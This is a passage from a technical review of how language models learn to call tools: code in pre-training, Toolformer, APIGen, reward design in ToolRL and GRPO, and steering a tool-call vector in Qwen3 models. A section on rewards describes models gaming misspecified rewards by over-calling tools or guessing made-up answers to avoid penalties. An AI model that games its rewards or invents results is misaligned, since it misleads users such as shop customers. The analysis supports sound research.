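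The 1B model never over-called on these prompts before its repair, but only because it rarely called any function. An over-calling rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of correct calls.

Code did not teach the 600M when to call a tool. The model seems to give the call token a high probability regardless of the prompt. One training example explicitly tells it not to use a tool, and it called one anyway at all 15 checkpoints that Santillana tested. Fine-tuning on tool examples made this worse. The share of correct calls on the new prompts rose from 0.428 to 0.548, but the model then called a tool on 70 of the 72 prompts that needed none. Almost every example in that training set contained a call, so the model had little opportunity to learn when to answer directly.

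### Code, or a few million tokens of examples?

Santillana concludes that the mix of pre-training text determines whether a small model calls tools by default or needs a targeted repair. The argument is that every other difference favours the 1B, which failed despite having more parameters, more training and more tool examples. Santillana presents this as the leading explanation, not as proof, and calls the comparison a natural experiment. Each model also comes from a single training run, and runs with identical settings can evidently differ a lot, at least in over-calling. When Santillana ran one repair recipe twice with the data in a different order, the model handled a 0.389 share of no-call prompts correctly in one run and 0.569 in the other, at the same step.

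More training can also hurt. The earliest surviving checkpoint of the 1B, from step 36,000 of its second training phase, gave the call token a probability of 0.432 and wrote three of five test calls correctly, all of them exact copies of training answers. Over the next 12,000 steps, the model trained on about 3 billion tokens, 90 percent of them prose and 5 percent code, and the probability fell below one in a million. Santillana's argument counts these extra tokens in the 1B's favour, but they erased its memorised calling habit.

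The 600M model learned to write calls very early. Its first saved checkpoint comes after about 65 million tokens, less than one percent of its training, so it had had little time to learn from code. Yet it already assigned the call token a probability of 0.858 and wrote all five test calls in valid form, four of them with arguments of its own.

According to Santillana's account of the sampling, the training program was set to draw 45 percent Spanish text, 23 percent code, 22 percent security text and 10 percent instruction examples. The two smallest collections ran out early and the large ones filled the gap, so about 65 percent of the whole run was code and only 0.1 percent, or about 10 million tokens, was instruction examples.

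If the program kept to its settings until the examples ran out, the first 65 million tokens included about 6.5 million tokens of instruction examples, roughly two thirds of all the instruction tokens the model would see, and only about 15 million tokens of code. In that case, the model learned to call tools while training on data that was about 10 percent instruction examples and less than 25 percent code. The 65 percent figure mostly describes the data used afterwards.

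If the program had instead spread the examples evenly over the run, the model would have been trained on only about 65,000 tokens of them before that first checkpoint, perhaps a few hundred examples. A nearly untrained model is unlikely to have learned to write valid calls with new arguments from so few. The program therefore more likely sampled the examples heavily early in the run, so they could plausibly be what taught the model to write calls, rather than code.

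The paper can't settle this, because no exact record of the training text survives and its percentages are estimates from file sizes and the sampler's behaviour. The call token's probability also kept rising, to 0.9998 at step 30,000, about 2 billion tokens into the run. If the supply of examples had run out after 100 million tokens, one might expect the model to forget them, as the 1B model did. Either some examples kept coming, or training on code preserves the tendency to make calls, while training on prose erases it.

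That second possibility differs from Santillana's claim and is easier to test, because the 600M model's checkpoints are public. A researcher could continue training two copies of an early checkpoint, one on code and the other on prose, with no instruction examples in either dataset, and see which copy stops calling functions first.

The failure of the 1B model's tool phase is still hard to explain. Tool examples made up between a sixth and a third of the mixture, depending on which project record is used, yet none of the ten checkpoints saved during that phase wrote a valid call. Santillana attributes the failure to the small share of tool examples in a broad mixture. But the 600M model learned from a smaller share, and the later repair took only a few hundred steps. The 1B's prose-heavy training history may be the cause. An undetected fault in the tool phase is also a real possibility, since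 the project found faults elsewhere.

### Varying the share of code under control

Most earlier claims about the benefits of code rest on comparisons between finished models. Petty and colleagues point out that even pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama do not isolate the effect of code. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so it has seen more data in total as well as more code.

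Petty and colleagues therefore trained their own 374-million-parameter models on mixtures of web text from C4 and public code from GitHub. In one series, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens and replaced up to 90 percent of the prose with code. In another, they used 132 billion tokens of prose plus up to 132 billion tokens of code, and compared these models with prose-only models trained on the same total number of tokens. They trained on every mixture five times from different random starting points, so chance matters less here than in the VectraYX comparison.

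One of their tests comes surprisingly close to a function call. After fine-tuning, the model had to translate English sentences into a formal notation. "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" becomes:

```text
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

The notation has a name, brackets and named arguments, much like a call in Python. The test sentences put familiar words or phrases into positions where the model had not seen them during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose with the share of code in pre-training. For the harder sentences in this notation, the best-fitting line rises by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code, with total training held constant. On that line, a code share of 6 to 13 percent, the range reported for open corpora, would add one or two points.

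The improvement came from models with more code in pre-training more often putting the right word in the right argument. Petty and colleagues checked separately whether the brackets in each answer balanced, and more code made almost no difference to that. This fits poorly with Santillana's explanation, which relies on code teaching the rules of brackets and quotes. However, balanced brackets are a crude measure of syntax, and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the notation had probably taught every model where the brackets go. If the result carries over to function calls, code would help models fill in arguments, where the parallel between programs and tool calls had seemed weakest.

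More code also lowered accuracy on general knowledge, on turning active sentences into passive ones, and on a test of implied meaning. In an example from that last test, one speaker asks "But aren't you afraid?", the other replies that sharks never attack anybody, and the model has to decide whether the reply means yes or no. A shop's assistant needs a similar skill to recognise when a customer is asking for a refund without saying so. More code could therefore improve the arguments of a call but worsen the decision about whether to make it. This is speculation, since Petty and colleagues did not test function calling.

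In 2024, Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues ran a comparable study, *To Code, or Not To Code?*, using models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters and a constant amount of training data. Santillana cites it for gains in reasoning and world knowledge. Petty and colleagues stress that knowledge declined as the share of code grew, and that performance on natural-language tasks declined above 25 percent code. Both can be true if a moderate amount of code helps and a large amount displaces too much prose. This study did not measure function calls either.

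In 2022, Aman Madaan and colleagues compared existing models on structured output, such as the steps of an everyday task and the dependencies between them. Models trained on code did better than text models of similar size when they could write the answer as code. A JSON call or one with GLM's tags looks less like the code these models were trained on, so the advantage may be smaller for such calls.

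### Whether code should come early or late

If the early examples taught the 600M to call, code may still have made those examples more effective. That would show up as an interaction, with fine-tuning achieving more in a model that already knows code. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, have results that bear on this, although for writing Python and not for calling tools. They compared PanGu, a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters and text-only training, with a similar model that they trained on text and Python. They then fine-tuned both on instructions and scored the resulting programs by their overlap with reference solutions:

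| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Score on Python tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | None | 0.52 |
| Text and code | None | 5.06 |
| Text | Text | 0.00 |
| Text | Text and code | 5.61 |
| Text and code | Text and code | 24.88 |

Models trained on code in both pre-training and fine-tuning scored far higher than those trained on code in only one stage. The analogous result for function calling would be that a few thousand example calls help a model much more if its pre-training included code. But the models compared also differ in other ways. Petty and colleagues note that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only one on 26.5 billion, and that the networks and optimizer settings differ somewhat. The tokenizers differ too, and only the code model's has special tokens for runs of spaces, which are very common in Python. The scores are also probably noisy, since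 a text-only PanGu with 13 billion parameters scored only 1.88 after the same code fine-tuning, while the small one scored 5.61.

Ma and colleagues also claim that code in pre-training improves general reasoning, but some of their evidence is very weak. On their logic test, the score rose from 36.36 to 40.90 percent, or from 8 to 9 correct answers out of 22.

A comparison from early 2024 gets closer to tool use, because the model could write a program to compute its answer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of its DeepSeek-LLM on different combinations of general text, code and mathematics, then tested them on school-level word problems. In one version of the test the models reasoned in words, and in the other they followed a few worked examples in the prompt to write a Python program whose output was the answer.

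| Further training, in billions of tokens | Solved in words | Solved with Python |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 general text | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 400 code | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| 400 general text, then 150 mathematics | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| 400 code, then 150 mathematics | 21.9% | 17.4% |
| 150 mathematics | 20.5% | 11.4% |
| 400 code and 150 mathematics, mixed | 17.6% | 19.7% |

The first two rows are the best-controlled test of code in this section because both models had the same amount of further training. Code nearly quadrupled the success rate with Python compared with general text. In the last two rows, adding code to mathematics made the model worse at solving problems in words and much better at solving them with a program. Code therefore seems to improve a model's ability to write executable programs more than its reasoning, which gives some support to the idea that training on code helps models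 call external programs.

The order of training also mattered. The model solved 40.0 percent of the tasks in a separate Python programming test after the code stage, but 17.0 percent after the mathematics stage that followed. The model trained on code and mathematics mixed together solved 39.4 percent. VectraYX-1B similarly lost its tendency to make calls during a long stretch of training on prose. A developer who wants to preserve skills learned from code should probably keep some code in the mixture until the end of training.

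Writing a Python program for an interpreter is a simple form of programmatic tool calling, but the test left out several parts of function calling. The model always had to use the same tool, so it didn't have to decide whether to call a tool or which one to call. It also didn't have to read a tool definition. It answered in ordinary program code, which the copies with a code stage had just been trained on, instead of a special format for calls.

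### Which features of code do the work

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to find out which properties of code help models reason. They collected 120,000 programming tasks with solutions in ten languages, damaged the solutions in controlled ways and fine-tuned a separate model on each version. They removed the spaces and line breaks from some versions. Others had meaningless variable names, comments from unrelated programs, or nonsense words in place of keywords such as "if" and "return". The team also had another model rewrite the solutions as pseudocode, flowcharts or numbered steps in English. In all, they ran 3,331 experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

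Changes to the structure of the code generally hurt performance more than changes to names, keywords and comments, especially in mathematics and programming. Pseudocode and flowcharts often worked as well as real code for tasks other than writing programs, while numbered steps in English usually did worst. Code with misleading comments was often nearly as useful as the original. The benefit of training on code thus seems to depend more on its visible regularity than on whether it would run.

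These results are at most weak evidence about function calling. Waheed and colleagues did not test it, and they had another model score most of the generated programs because their small models often failed to write code that ran. A function call must be exactly right, including the names, so their finding that names matter less than structure could easily be reversed for calls.

The experiments also provide little evidence about pre-training itself. All the models came from recent families such as Qwen3 and Llama 3, which had already been trained on a great deal of code. Fine-tuning them on damaged code shows what they can still learn or unlearn. How function calling differs between models that saw different amounts of code in pre-training remains an open question.

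### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the share of code in a large model's pre-training and then measured function calling. The studies that did vary the share of code trained models with at most about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use have, and tested other abilities. Large AI companies may have run the comparison internally, since they have to choose a share of code for every new model.

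Santillana proposes a small version, with two or three models of 130 to 260 million parameters trained on data that contains, for example, 10, 35 and 65 percent code and the same 0.1 percent of instruction examples. The instruction examples would have to be spread evenly through training or come at the end. If the training program again draws most of them at the start, the models will learn to call functions before their shares of code can have much effect, and they may all perform alike. It would also help to train one set of models without any instruction examples and test it with a few sample calls in the prompt, to show what code contributes on its own.

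The scoring should separate valid syntax, tool selection, argument filling and the decision whether to call a tool, because the results so far suggest that code affects them differently. Each mixture also needs several runs, given how much two identical repairs of VectraYX-1B differed. The experiment would therefore take a lot of compute even with small models. Petty and colleagues estimate that repeating their pre-training of 374-million-parameter models would take about 750 days on one of Google's AI chips.

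## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for tool calling

A model may learn what a call looks like from code, or from a few thousand examples, as VectraYX-1B did in its repair, but it must also learn which tool to call and when. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate conversations that contain the right calls, usually generated by another model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Both methods need a way to tell good calls from bad ones.

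### Toolformer: keeping the calls that help

At the start of 2023 there were few examples of function calls to imitate, so Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model make its own. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and gave it a calculator, a calendar, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine and a translator. The calls appear in the middle of ordinary text:

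```text
Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or [Calculator(400 / 1400) → 0.29] 29%) passed the test.
```

Toolformer prompted GPT-J with a few examples for each tool to add tool calls to web pages. It computed the probability that GPT-J would start a call at each position in a page, kept the most likely positions, sampled several calls for each and ran all of them.

Many of these calls were useless, so the last step was a filter. It uses the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text that actually follows. A call at position i affects the loss on the next five tokens, with more weight on the nearest:

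L(z) = −[5 log p(xᵢ) + 4 log p(xᵢ₊₁) + 3 log p(xᵢ₊₂) + 2 log p(xᵢ₊₃) + log p(xᵢ₊₄)] / 15

Each probability depends on the page so far and on z, which is some text that the researchers put in front of the page. They tried nothing, the call alone, and the call with its result. A call survives if

min(L(nothing), L(call)) − L(call with result) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that they chose separately for each tool. Suppose that in the example above only the probability of "29" depends on z, and that it takes these invented values:

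| Text in front of the page | Probability of "29" | Contribution to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| The call | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| The call with its result | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The difference is 0.84 − 0.17 = 0.67, so the call is kept at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0. The comparison includes the call without its result because the text of a call can itself be a hint. Given "400 / 1400", a model might predict the percentage without a calculator.

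In the real data, a call asking the question-answering tool for the length of the Nile scored 2.08. A call dividing 85 by 23 scored −0.02 on a page where the next number was an unrelated 65 percent. The filter isn't perfect, since a search for "Fast train success" on a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!" returned a passage about a song from 1971 and still scored 0.92.

Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the pages with the surviving calls inserted. The resulting model solved 40.4 percent of the school maths problems in the ASDiv test, compared with 7.5 percent for plain GPT-J and 14.0 percent for GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger.

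The model learned less about when to call than these scores suggest, because the software forced a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely tokens. Under this rule, the model called a tool for every question in one factual set and answered 26.3 percent correctly. When the software simply took the most likely token, the model called a tool for 8.5 percent of the questions and answered 19.3 percent correctly, hardly better than the 18.9 percent without tools. Its choices still showed some judgement, which the ten-token rule removed while raising the overall scores. On a test of completing factual statements, the model got 44.3 percent right among those it chose to answer directly, compared with 34.9 percent over the whole test when it had no tools.

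### What the GPT-2 results say about code

Schick and colleagues also applied their method to four GPT-2 models, with three of the tools. The models with 124 and 355 million parameters gained almost nothing from tools, except from Wikipedia search. Tools clearly helped the models with 775 million parameters or more. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to, without a dedicated code corpus, although some of those pages must have contained code. GPT-J's training data included public code from GitHub.

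A model therefore doesn't need much code in its training data to learn simple calls from examples. Each call in the experiment was just a tool's name and one piece of text in brackets. The models wrote no JSON, and they used the same tools in training and testing, so they never had to read a tool definition. Code would be most likely to help with reading definitions and filling in several typed parameters. The experiment also didn't compare models of equal size trained on different amounts of code, so it can't show how much faster or better a model with more code would have learned.

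Toolformer's method has other limits. Toolformer sampled each call independently, so the model never saw one call use the result of another. The method is also wasteful, since processing more than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator calls. It also has to run every candidate call to find out whether it helps, which is harmless with a calculator but not with issue_refund.

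Later projects trained models to use tools by referring to the tools' documentation. According to Lambert, Gorilla covered 1,645 APIs from three public collections of machine-learning models. Hu and colleagues explain that it combined fine-tuning with retrieval so the model could consult current documentation when it wrote a call. ToolLLM covered more than 16,000 APIs and used training examples from a stronger model.

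### Which tokens the model learns to write

A supervised training example is a whole conversation, in the same format that the chat template will produce when the model is in use. For the shop's assistant, it would contain these parts:

| Part of the example | Who writes it in use | Counts in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool definitions and standing instructions | The shop's developer | No |
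| "Where is my order 4417?" | Customer | No |
| The call to get_order | Model | Yes |
| The order record | Runtime | No |
| "Order 4417 left the warehouse on 16 November…" | Model | Yes |

If mₜ is 1 for tokens that the model has to write and 0 for all others, the loss is

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

Developers call this masking, and Lambert describes it as the usual way to handle tool results. The order record stays in the context, so the model still learns to base its answer on it. But the model is not trained to write order records, so it is less likely to invent one.

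Toolformer applied the ordinary language-modeling loss to its annotated pages, apparently including the tool results. Training on those results may explain why the model, with its tools switched off, still solved 14.8 percent of the ASDiv math problems, compared with 9.6 percent for a GPT-J fine-tuned on the same kind of pages without calls. Schick and colleagues suspect that the calculator examples taught it some arithmetic.

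### APIGen: examples that have to run

Writing conversations by hand is expensive, so most examples of tool calls now come from models. A program can test these calls by executing them, which is an advantage over other synthetic text. In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) used such tests to build a set of 60,000 examples at the software company Salesforce.

They began with the 16,464 APIs in ToolLLM's collection. Only 3,539 remained after they removed those that had broken documentation, took no parameters or failed a test request. They added 134 Python functions, then gave language models a few function definitions at a time and asked for new user requests with matching calls. In their format, an example for the shop would look like this:

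```json
{
  "query": "Where is my order 4417?",
  "tools": [{"name": "get_order", "description": "Look up one order.",
             "parameters": {"order_id": {"type": "string", "required": true}}}],
  "answers": [{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "4417"}}]
}
```

Each example had to pass three checks. A format checker rejected malformed JSON and calls to functions or parameters that don't exist. An execution checker ran each call and rejected those that failed. Another language model then compared the request with the calls and their results, because calls can run without errors and still be wrong. For example, a user might ask about two cities and the calls might cover only one.

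The four generating models each had a target of 40,000 examples. These are the results for the best and the worst:

| Outcome | DeepSeek-V2-Chat | DeepSeek-Coder-33B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the format check | 817 | 4,311 |
| Failed when executed | 3,359 | 15,496 |
| Did not match the request | 2,165 | 6,424 |
| Passed | 33,659 | 13,769 |

DeepSeek-Coder specialises in programming, yet half of the examples it wrote had format errors or didn't run. A model specialised in programming can therefore still be bad at writing calls. But DeepSeek-Coder is much smaller than DeepSeek-V2-Chat, so comparing the two doesn't show that code is useless for calls.

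Three people inspected 600 of the released examples and found problems in 28, mostly wrong values or too many calls. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a DeepSeek-Coder model with about 7 billion parameters on the data. It scored 85.65 percent on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test, scoring higher than several versions of GPT-4. The original model had scored 40.41 percent, but it had to write calls by following a prompt rather than using a format it had been trained on. Adding rejected examples back to the training data lowered performance, especially for a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters.

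Fine-tuning on examples of calls greatly improved a code model's tool calling. But without the same fine-tuning on a similar model pre-trained on little code, we can't tell whether pre-training on code helped.

### Longer conversations

APIGen's examples contain only one request each. ToolACE, another synthetic dataset from 2024, consists of multi-turn conversations. In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned the 11,300 conversations in ToolACE's public version into 10,830 single calls with written reasoning. To check the reasoning, they had a model regenerate each call from it. They kept the example if the new call matched the original exactly, if it differed only in details such as argument order, or if another model judged that it answered the request.

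Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *GENESISFUNC*, used more models. One plays the user and another the assistant, while others choose tools, keep track of earlier topics to avoid repetition and pick the best of four drafts. Unlike APIGen, the pipeline doesn't execute the tools. A program checks the format and consistency of each conversation, GPT-4o checks its meaning, and people revise the doubtful cases, which took about 15 hours. Over 80 percent of the errors left after the automatic checks came from extracting arguments rather than from choosing the function or understanding the request. Executing the calls would catch some of these errors, but it would miss a valid order number that belongs to a different order.

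All 1,000 tools in GenesisFunc come from the BFCL evaluation set, so a good BFCL score for a model trained on this data is weak evidence of how it handles new tools. Xu and colleagues also tested their model on two other benchmarks. Their BFCL results suggest that such datasets now help less than APIGen did in 2024. On the part of the test that doesn't come from real users, Qwen3-8B scored 88.6 percent without this additional training, and ToolACE-8B, a model fine-tuned on ToolACE, scored 91.0. Qwen3 had presumably already been trained on many function calls.

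### Why some examples must not contain a call

After fine-tuning on examples that almost all contained tool calls, VectraYX-600M called a tool for nearly every prompt that needed none. This happens because training minimizes the model's loss. If a share q of the examples starts with the call token and the model can't yet tell which ones, its loss is lowest when it always gives that token probability q. With q = 1, it learns to call a tool whatever the user writes.

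Liu and colleagues therefore made 8,000 examples without a call. They took finished examples and removed either a tool that the answer needed or one of its required parameters. In their example, a user asks for the weather on a certain day, but the only tool gives house prices, or the weather tool has no parameter for the date. The right answer becomes an empty call or a short explanation. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model made no call in 80.4 percent of the BFCL cases with no suitable function, compared with 57.1 percent for the original model and 2.1 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

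Removing tools automatically can create wrong labels, because one of the remaining tools might do the same job. More importantly, these examples always have something missing, so they don't cover a customer who writes only to say thank you for an order. To handle that case, a model needs conversations in which a suitable tool is available but the assistant answers directly. ToolACE and GenesisFunc both include direct answers, and the assistant in GenesisFunc can also ask for missing information.

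### Learning from scored attempts

Supervised fine-tuning treats one answer as right and doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same request, and a program gives each a numerical reward. The simplest reward for a tool call is 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. A comparison model in *SpaceTools* (2025) learned this way, with a reward only when the format, tool name and all arguments matched a reference call. Because the program only compares calls, the tools don't have to run during training.

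Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, gave partial credit instead. The format earns 1 if the required parts of the answer appear in the right order, and 0 otherwise. For a single call, correctness earns one point for the tool's name, one for the set of parameter names and one for each correct value. If R is the number of points and S the maximum, then

reward = format + 6R/S − 3

which lies between −3 and 4. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward rᵢ with the others for the same request. If μ is their mean and σ their standard deviation, the advantage of attempt i is

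Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + η)

where η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too much at once.

Suppose the right call is a refund of 24 euros on order 4417. This has two arguments, so S is 4. Qian and colleagues sampled four attempts per request, which might come out like this:

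| Attempt | Points | Format | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct call | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | +0.74 |
| Correct call | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | +0.74 |
| Refund of 240 euros | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | +0.22 |
| Reply in words, no call | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −1.69 |

The mean is 1.875 and the standard deviation 2.88. The refund of 240 euros is above average in this group, so training makes it slightly more likely. If the fourth attempt had also been correct, the refund's advantage would have been −1.73. Partial credit helps a model that rarely gets a call completely right, but for a while it can reinforce wrong calls. With the all-or-nothing reward, the wrong refund would have an advantage of −1 in this group, the same as the reply without a call.

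*ToolVision* (2026), a paper on tools for analysing images, points out that the formula gives every attempt in a group an advantage of zero if all are right or all are wrong, so the model can't learn from that group. Before its repair, VectraYX-1B gave the call token a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. With four attempts per request, only about one group in 2,500 would have contained a call. Such a model needs supervised examples before reinforcement learning can help much.

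### What ToolRL found

Qian and colleagues used 4,000 training examples, 2,000 from ToolACE, 1,000 from Salesforce's xLAM data and 1,000 from Hammer with random names for tools and parameters. They split longer conversations into single steps, with everything before each step in the prompt. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same models on the same 4,000 examples. The table gives the overall BFCL scores:

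| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% |

Reinforcement learning was clearly better for the three Qwen models and made no difference for Llama. Qian and colleagues suggest that Llama adapts less well to this kind of training. Differences in pre-training, including the amount of code, might also matter, but the experiment can't separate them.

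Models given a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards during training but performed worse than models that started directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned models had memorised patterns in the examples. This result is consistent with the argument about VectraYX-1B, because the Qwen and Llama models had already been through instruction training and got some attempts right from the start.

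Qian and colleagues also say the model learned to reject unsuitable tools without explicit training. That seems doubtful, because half of the training examples came from ToolACE, which they describe as teaching a model when to call a tool and when to answer directly.

### Rewarding the reflection instead of the call

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) tried a less direct method on APIGen's data. When a model writes a wrong call, it must briefly explain what went wrong and then try again. If the second call is right, GRPO rewards only the tokens of the explanation and sets the advantage for all other tokens, including those of the call, to zero.

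| Model | First try, before and after training | Second try, before and after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 32.6% → 48.6% | 34.8% → 52.9% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 66.4% → 72.2% | 69.4% → 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 64.9% → 68.7% | 70.9% → 74.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion | 47.5% → 52.9% | 50.2% → 56.0% |

The paper's main gain of 18.1 percentage points compares the smallest model's second tries before and after training. The improvement on first tries is more surprising, because the model hasn't written a reflection yet. Bensal and colleagues think practice in reflection improves reasoning in general. A simpler explanation is that a good reflection on a failed call describes the correct call, so rewarding the reflection also trains the model on correct calls.

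With two tries, the trained 7-billion-parameter model slightly beat a Qwen2 model ten times its size without this training, which scored 76.6 percent. But the small model had trained on examples from the same dataset as the test. The second try also depends on a checker that has the right answer, which a shop doesn't have. The shop's refund function can reject an amount that is too high, but a refund to the wrong customer may go through without an error.

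### Simulated tools in larger models

The experiments so far reward single calls. For longer tasks, as Lambert describes, the model makes calls and receives results until the task ends, then gets a reward. This requires something that responds to each call. Real services are slow and may charge for requests, and a half-trained model could do harm if it practised on real data, such as bank customers' accounts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common solution, in which a model writes calls and receives simulated results. Some developers do without existing tools. The method in *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026), for example, turns ordinary text into conversations with tool calls.

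Moonshot AI described a large system of this kind in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model. The company collected thousands of real tool definitions from MCP servers and had models invent many more. One model played the user, and a simulator played the tools and kept track of what earlier calls had changed. Another model judged the conversations against written criteria, and those that met them became examples for supervised fine-tuning. During later reinforcement learning, programs scored the tasks with checkable results, and Kimi K2 itself judged other answers against written criteria.

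For DeepSeek-V3.2, also from 2025, DeepSeek relied more on programs. An agent built small environments for tasks such as planning a trip, each with a database, functions for using it and a program that checks the solution. It then gradually made the tasks harder. Functions that run on a real database give consistent answers, whereas a model that simulates tools can contradict itself or accept a call that the real service would reject. But a model can simulate a service that nobody has written code for.

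*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) cites the reports on these two models, on Qwen3 and on others as evidence that synthetic data is now central to this kind of training. It also criticizes the developers for not releasing the data or describing in detail how they made it. As with K2-Horizon, outsiders therefore can't separate the effect of synthetic examples from that of code.

*KARL* (2026) describes a narrower system, for searching collections of documents. A model explores a collection with a search tool and writes questions and answers based on what it finds. Then a model attempts each question several times, and the developers discard questions that it solves almost always or almost never. This makes sense because, under the advantage formula, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all have the same outcome. With four attempts per question, this happens in 12.5 percent of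 groups if the model succeeds half the time, and in about 81 percent if it succeeds 95 percent of the time.

### When rewards teach the wrong thing

A reward based on exact matches penalizes a correct call that differs from the reference. Dang and colleagues found that matching failed when arguments came in a different order or when a call included a harmless optional argument. If about 5 percent of APIGen's examples have flaws, as the human check suggests, a model trained to match them exactly will also sometimes get a reward for a wrong value or an unnecessary call.

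Rewards can also cause over-calling unexpectedly. Qian and colleagues tried a bonus for longer reasoning, hoping it would improve the calls. Without the bonus, the smallest Qwen model refrained from calling in 56.4 percent of the BFCL cases that had no suitable function. With the bonus, this fell to 4.5 percent, and the model's overall score fell from 46.2 to 33.2 percent. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model declined much less, and Llama hardly changed.

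The choice of algorithm also mattered. Trained with the same reward but with PPO, an older method that doesn't compare attempts within a group, the smallest model refrained from making a call in only 18.1 percent of these cases. Before training, it had refrained in 82.5 percent, but it had also missed more than half of the cases that needed a call.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model isn't penalized for extra searches. They might help and rarely hurt, so the model may learn to search every time. *MATCH* (2026) lists two methods that try to prevent this. OTC-PO adds a penalty for inefficient use of calls, and AutoTIR includes a signal for tool misuse in the reward. However, a model can avoid a penalty by guessing. For the shop, a made-up delivery date would be worse than an unnecessary call to get_order.

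*ToolVision* measures beforehand whether a tool is needed. The model attempts each question with and without tools, and the reward favours calls only where tools improve its results. On other questions, calls earn no bonus and overuse is still penalised. This works for questions with a known answer, where a program can compare the two sets of attempts. The method is harder to apply to refunds, because the model always needs a tool to issue one, and whether it should do so depends on whether the customer asked for the money and is entitled to it.

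## How the network decides whether to call and which tool

Fine-tuning and rewards change how often a model calls tools, but test scores don't show how the model chooses a particular call. With open-weight models, researchers can record the values the network computes while it reads a request, change some of them and see whether the call changes too.

### Hidden states, patching and steering

A language model processes its prompt in layers, of which Qwen3-8B has 36. After each layer, every token in the prompt has a hidden state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer adds to these states the outputs of its attention heads and of a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's state to compute scores called logits, which it converts into probabilities for the next token.

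A simple classifier, known as a probe, can test whether a hidden state contains some piece of information, but information can be present without affecting the output. Activation patching tests for an effect without retraining the model. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output changes. Steering, which also requires no retraining, adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers as long as the hidden state) to the hidden state before the model continues.

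### One verb and one vector

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked inside Qwen3-8B for the decision to call a tool. With reasoning switched off, this model starts every call with its call token, so the first token of the reply shows whether it is calling a tool. The researchers gave it a file-writing tool and pairs of programming requests that differed by one verb, such as a request to write the body of a function and a request to discuss it. They kept 500 pairs in which the model called the tool for the first request and answered the second in words.

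They then patched states from the first run into the second. In early layers the state at the verb mattered most. By layer 24 it was the state at the last token of the prompt, and copying that single state produced a call in all 200 pairs set aside for testing. To separate the decision from the details of each task, they averaged the difference over the other 300 pairs:

μ = (1/300) Σ [h(action requestᵢ) − h(analysis requestᵢ)]

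Here h is the state of the last prompt token at layer 24. Action requests use verbs such as "write" and "save", and analysis requests use verbs such as "discuss" and "explore". Gong and colleagues call μ the tool-call vector. Adding it to the state for an analysis request always produced a call, and subtracting it from the state for an action request always prevented one. Adding the vector raised the average logit of the call token from 25.1 to 32.5. If the other logits stayed the same, this increase would multiply the odds of a call by about 1,600.

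These perfect scores come from selected prompts, in which one verb cleanly flips the outcome. Gong and colleagues also tried the vector in τ²-bench, a test in which a model serves simulated customers over many turns. The conversations for Qwen3-8B were 5,385 to 15,690 tokens long and offered 16 to 43 tools. Each model in the table has its own vector:

| Model | Calls suppressed by subtracting the vector | Text replies turned into calls by adding it |
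| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
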